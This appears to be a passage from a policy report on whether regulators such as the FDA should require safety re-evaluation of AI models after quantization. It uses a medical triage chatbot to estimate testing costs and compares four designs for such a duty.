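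The manufacturer keeps the 16-bit weights, their exact software settings and enough reserved servers to switch back within 15 minutes, and rehearses this rollback before release. After a rollback, clinicians review the emergencies that the 4-bit version missed and contact patients who may still be in danger.

The plan supports the third premise for decisions that clinicians can define, such as recognizing an emergency. The manufacturer can set the cases, margins and sample sizes for these decisions before it produces a 4-bit model. The plan supports the premise less well for attacks, because 20,000 failed attempts don't show what a more inventive attacker would achieve. Even the clinical numbers depend on guesses about flip rates, which the manufacturer would have to check with a small trial conversion.

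The plan would also reject some good models. If the six tests in the table were independent, a 4-bit version as good as the original would fail at least one of them about one time in seven. Adding tests reduces the risk of missing a particular harm but increases false rejections.

### The cost of testing

Clinicians' time would account for most of the cost. Running the cases in the table three times each and the attacks on both versions would take about 79,000 conversations. At 1,000 tokens per conversation and 1,000 tokens a second, one server could generate them in about 22 hours. Writing the clinical cases would take much longer. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on each of the 6,000 cases in the four clinical and long-conversation sets, they would need 2,000 hours, or $300,000 at $150 an hour.

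The manufacturer would need many of those cases for the original authorization anyway. Each later conversion would then cost far less. Clinicians would review about 260 flips and a random sample of 300 replies that the AI judge had passed, which would take about 47 hours at five minutes each. Reviewing disagreements after release would take another 85 hours. The total would be about $20,000 per conversion, not counting the AI judge, the attackers' time, fresh sealed cases or the extra servers.

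A chatbot that sees 20,000 emergencies a year would miss 200 more of them if its detection rate fell by one percentage point. If only one conversion in 20 does that much damage, testing all 20 would cost about $400,000, or $2,000 for each emergency that would otherwise be missed in the first year. The fourth premise looks sound for this chatbot.

The case for requiring a safety re-evaluation after every quantization is much weaker for small companies and low-risk products. Suppose a 70-billion-weight model needs two accelerator cards at 16 bits and one at 4 bits, and each card costs $2 an hour. A company that runs 50 cards would save about $438,000 a year by quantizing, so it would recover the $20,000 cost of the tests in under three weeks. A company that runs two cards would save about $17,500 a year, which is less than the tests cost. It might keep the slower model, raise its prices or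 leave the market. The requirement could therefore favour large companies even if it applied equally to everyone.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework for generative devices that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. A burdensome re-evaluation requirement could also reduce safety. If a company had to repeat an expensive evaluation whenever it changed a model's number format, it might put off moving to a newer model that made fewer mistakes, because it would have to quantize and evaluate that model too.

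Regulators could reduce the burden without dropping the tests. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could run benchmarks and maintain evaluation datasets. If ten small companies shared the $300,000 set of cases, each would pay $30,000, although the cases would be more likely to leak with more users. Abou Mrad and colleagues would require more or less evidence depending on the plausible harm, the number of patients and decisions affected, the degree of clinician oversight and how quickly someone can reverse the change. Under that approach, a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release might be enough for a narrow, low-risk change.

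### Who could require the tests

The FDA could come closest to imposing the duty, at least on medical devices. It can refuse to authorize a device whose manufacturer hasn't shown that it is safe and effective. When it authorizes a new type of moderate-risk device through the De Novo pathway, it can also set special controls, which are binding requirements for that device and later ones of the same type. A special control for triage chatbots could require testing before any change of number format. The FDA has not proposed this, and the possibility is inferred from its general powers.

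The FDA's existing documents create no duty to re-evaluate a model after quantization. In its PCCP guidance, the FDA uses "should" for recommendations, not requirements. Lenz thinks the August 2026 discussion paper's ideas for testing before release fit within existing processes, but its ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. A duty to test a quantized model before release would therefore be easier to establish than a duty to monitor it afterwards.

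Outside medicine, no US agency authorizes a language model before its developer releases it. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 give some developers duties that could cover a quantized model, but they let developers define many of the triggers for those duties. Buyers may be able to act sooner than legislators because they don't need a new law. A hospital, bank or government department could refuse to buy access to a model unless the supplier tested every number format in which it serves the model, though this would protect only the buyer's own users.

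Regulators would struggle to find every volunteer who quantizes an open-weight model and uploads the result, and most of these volunteers can't afford a full evaluation. A more practical rule would put the duty to re-evaluate on whoever offers the quantized model to the public or uses it to make decisions about people. A volunteer's upload could then remain untested until a company or hospital wanted to use it.

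### Why a PCCP is hard to copy

A PCCP exists to spare manufacturers from filing submissions rather than to make them run tests, even though its combination of a named change, a test and a pass mark makes it look like a natural template for a general duty to re-evaluate. The FDA says its approach would often be "least burdensome". Brown and Szewczyk recommend PCCPs to companies because an authorized plan can bring improvements to market much sooner.

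That benefit persuades a manufacturer to accept the tests. A PCCP is optional, so a company that considers the tests too strict can leave quantization out of the plan and follow the ordinary rules. A general duty to re-evaluate would make the tests compulsory without giving the company a faster route to market. Companies would then have more reason to avoid the duty, for example by arguing that a change of format didn't count as quantization.

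The scheme also depends on marketing authorization, which general-purpose models lack. A device manufacturer that misses a criterion can't release the change under its plan, but the developer of a general-purpose model could miss a similar criterion in a voluntary plan and release the model anyway. The FDA's proposed master file for foundation models would not change this, because it would not authorize the models.

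Authorization also defines what to test. The triage chatbot has an intended use and intended patients, so testers know which patients' emergencies to include. People use a general-purpose model to write code, translate letters and ask about chest pain. No single group of users represents all of these uses, and a drop in performance that is trivial when the model writes poetry might be fatal when it triages a patient.

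Behavioural tests transfer better than clinical ones. A model should refuse to help someone build a biological weapon whatever else it is used for, so testers can set a pass mark for that refusal without defining an intended population.

A law for general-purpose models could still borrow several features of a PCCP. Developers could declare their number formats and pass marks before testing, compare each version with both the original and the previous version, and withhold any version that fails. As device regulation does, the law would have to provide for an initial evaluation to compare against, an outside reviewer to check that the pass marks are reasonable, and a penalty for releasing a model that missed them.

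### Four designs for a duty

If legislators or regulators accepted the five premises, they would still have to decide when the tests take place. The table compares four options. The comparison is this report's own, although parts of each design appear in published proposals.

| Design | When someone has to test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test every time | Before any quantized version goes into service | Nobody has to guess which conversions are harmless | Costs multiply with each format and chip |
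| Re-test below a set precision | Before release, if the format uses fewer bits than the threshold | Spares many conversions that appear harmless | Bit count is a poor guide to damage |
| Evaluate all planned precisions | Once, before the developer first releases the model | The developer has the original and can still correct the problem | Misses formats that others create later |
| Monitor after release | Continuously, while people use the model | Can reveal failures that nobody foresaw | People may suffer the harm before anyone detects it |

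**Re-testing every time** is closest to the FDA's idea, quoted by Innolitics, that a modified device be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities". This rule is easy to understand and hard to evade, but a cloud provider may offer a model in many forms. Seven weight formats, three types of chip and two cache formats would make 42 combinations. If each combination needed 47 hours of clinical review before release, costing about $7,000, the total for a single model would be close to $300,000.

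The provider wouldn't need to test every combination equally. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change, with targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for changes that may affect core behaviour. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on AI agents, likewise calls for a process to determine when a change is material enough to need re-evaluation. But someone then has to judge which changes are minor. Requiring a short test for every quantization would at least base that judgment on evidence. For example, a company might run 500 clinical and behavioural cases on the model before and after quantization, and proceed to the full plan if the results differed by more than ordinary variation.

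**A precision threshold** would save the most work on 8-bit conversions, which usually do little damage. But any threshold would be wrong for some models. A rule covering only formats below 8 bits would have exempted the 8-bit cache format that did the most damage in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Kadadekar's 4-bit GGUF versions mostly passed, while the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions mostly failed.

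The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that sharp cutoffs in the FDA's proposed risk grid could lead manufacturers to base their designs on the cutoffs instead of the actual risk. A precision threshold would encourage the same behaviour. A company could keep a few layers at high precision to raise the average bit count just above the threshold, without protecting the layers that matter for refusals. Regulators could more safely use precision to decide how many tests a model needs, and still require a short test above the threshold.

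**Evaluating all planned precisions before release** most resembles a PCCP. The developer would list the formats it expected to serve, test each one and publish the results. It could also act on them before anyone used the model. Rath and Maliakkal propose simulating quantization during safety training so that the safe behaviour survives later compression. They also suggest a short round of safety training after quantization. A hospital that downloads the finished model usually can't do the first and may lack the expertise for the second.

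Having the developer test each format once would also avoid duplication. If 200 companies used the same 4-bit model, they could all rely on the developer's behavioural results, although each would still have to test its own product's prompts, filters and clinical tasks. But the developer can't test formats that don't exist yet, and it might list only the formats in which its model performs well.

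**Monitoring after release** would cost less at first and would cover conditions that no test reproduces. It works reasonably well for common decisions, as in the sample plan, where nurses could detect a one-point loss within about five weeks, but badly for rare and dangerous requests. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 includes such a request, and the quantized model answers one in 1,000 of those requests unsafely. The company would need about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply. The triage chatbot would take three years to have that many, and someone might die before the company learned of the problem. If a model runs on a user's own computer, its developer may see no conversations at all.

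The strongest arrangement combines the third design with a limited form of the first. The developer would evaluate every precision it planned to offer, and anyone who deployed an unlisted format would have to run at least a short comparison with the original. A triage chatbot would need something like the sample plan, while a tool that suggests film titles might need only the short comparison. Monitoring would add a safeguard for uses where a small loss could injure many people.

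Under this arrangement, testers need access to the original model to count flips and lost refusals. A rule requiring re-evaluation would therefore also have to require developers to keep the full-precision model and let testers use it, or at least to publish its answers to a standard set of cases. Some developers would object that access could expose their weights or help attackers. They could keep the weights private by running the comparison on their own servers while an independent tester supervises.
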